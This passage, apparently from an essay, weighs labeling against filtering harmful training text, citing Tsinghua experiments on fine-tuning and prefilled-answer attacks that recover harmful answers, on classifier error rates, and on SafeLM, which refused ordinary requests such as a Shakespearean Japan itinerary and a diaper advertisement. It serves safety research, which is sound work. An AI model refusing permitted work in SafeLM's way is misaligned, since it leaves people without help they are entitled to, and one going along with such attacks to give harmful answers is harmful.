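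*Beyond Safe Data* measures this weakness. The Tsinghua group simulated a customer fine-tuning the model. Normally, they mixed about 30 of their own training examples into the customer's data and made the model begin each answer with a reflection. A company that hosts its own model can insist on both precautions. With both, harmful requests never succeeded after fine-tuning on harmless data, and succeeded 7% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%.

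Labels are therefore a poor substitute for filtering when the text covers dangerous biology, because the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested kept most of that knowledge out of the model. The objection is weak for insults, because any model that can write English can write an insult.

Defenders of labels can reply that removing harmful text does not always remove what it teaches. The Tsinghua group showed this in MedSafetyWorld, an imaginary world of drugs and their effects. Its harmless texts include warnings that a certain drug causes heart failure. The only harmful texts reverse this, telling someone who wants to cause heart failure which drug to use. The researchers trained small models on different versions of these texts, then tried to get harmful answers by writing the start of the answer themselves or by fine-tuning the models on harmless examples.

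| Training text | Answer begun by the attacker | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful texts rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful texts removed, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

A model that had read only about side effects could often work backward to the harmful answer. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but correct answers to legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that fall was inevitable, because some of the legitimate questions were about dangerous side effects, which these models had never read about.

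The result suggests that filtering or rewriting may not be enough. It is weaker evidence for keeping harmful text, because the group had already removed that text from the corpus before adding the reflections. Working backward also takes only one step in a world this simple, while real expertise in making a weapon takes many steps.

### Wrong labels

The programs that write the labels make mistakes. On standard collections of test conversations, the Tsinghua group's safety program recognized 91.3% of harmful answers and 96.4% of harmless ones. It was much worse at judging requests, and flagged more than a third of the harmless ones as harmful. A classifier released by Maini and colleagues recognized only 70.2% of the harmful answers. Web pages differ from conversations, so the error rates in a corpus could be higher or lower.

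A wrong label does less damage to the record than a wrong rewrite. If a scorer mistakes an article about robotic sunglasses for a page about self-harm, a labeled corpus still contains the article. A developer with a better scorer can replace the label later, although the model would need retraining to benefit. But consistent mistakes in the same direction could still teach a lasting bias. If the scorer flagged most pages about lynching but few about other murders, the model would learn to avoid discussing lynching.

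### Notes that preach

Longer comments have the same problem as the classroom scripts, because whoever writes them decides what the reader should think. Aly wrote that the Munich editors had surrounded Hitler's text with notes as if it needed a "cordon sanitaire", a barrier against infection. He would have preferred a shorter edition that invited questions instead of automatic resistance. A reader who finds the notes tiresome can at least skip them and read Hitler, as Aly evidently did when he found passages he thought the editors had misjudged.

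A model cannot skip moralizing text in its corpus, and that text may affect how it treats ordinary requests. The Tsinghua group gave 300 everyday requests to SafeLM, the model trained on the classroom scripts, refusals and moral lessons. A judging model rated 88.7% of its answers helpful, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with reflections. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, giving as one reason that this was not "culturally appropriate". It also refused to write an advertisement for diapers. The lessons may not be the cause, because SafeLM was also fine-tuned differently and its training text included warning tags. Short verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe" leave less room for moralizing because they contain no advice.

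On the printed page, position and type size show which words are Hitler's and which are the historians'. A program that extracts plain text for training from the online edition could easily drop the notes, or run them into Hitler's sentences so that his claims and the corrections seem to come from one writer. A developer who wants a model to learn from such an edition would have to mark in the text itself where the original stops and the commentary begins.
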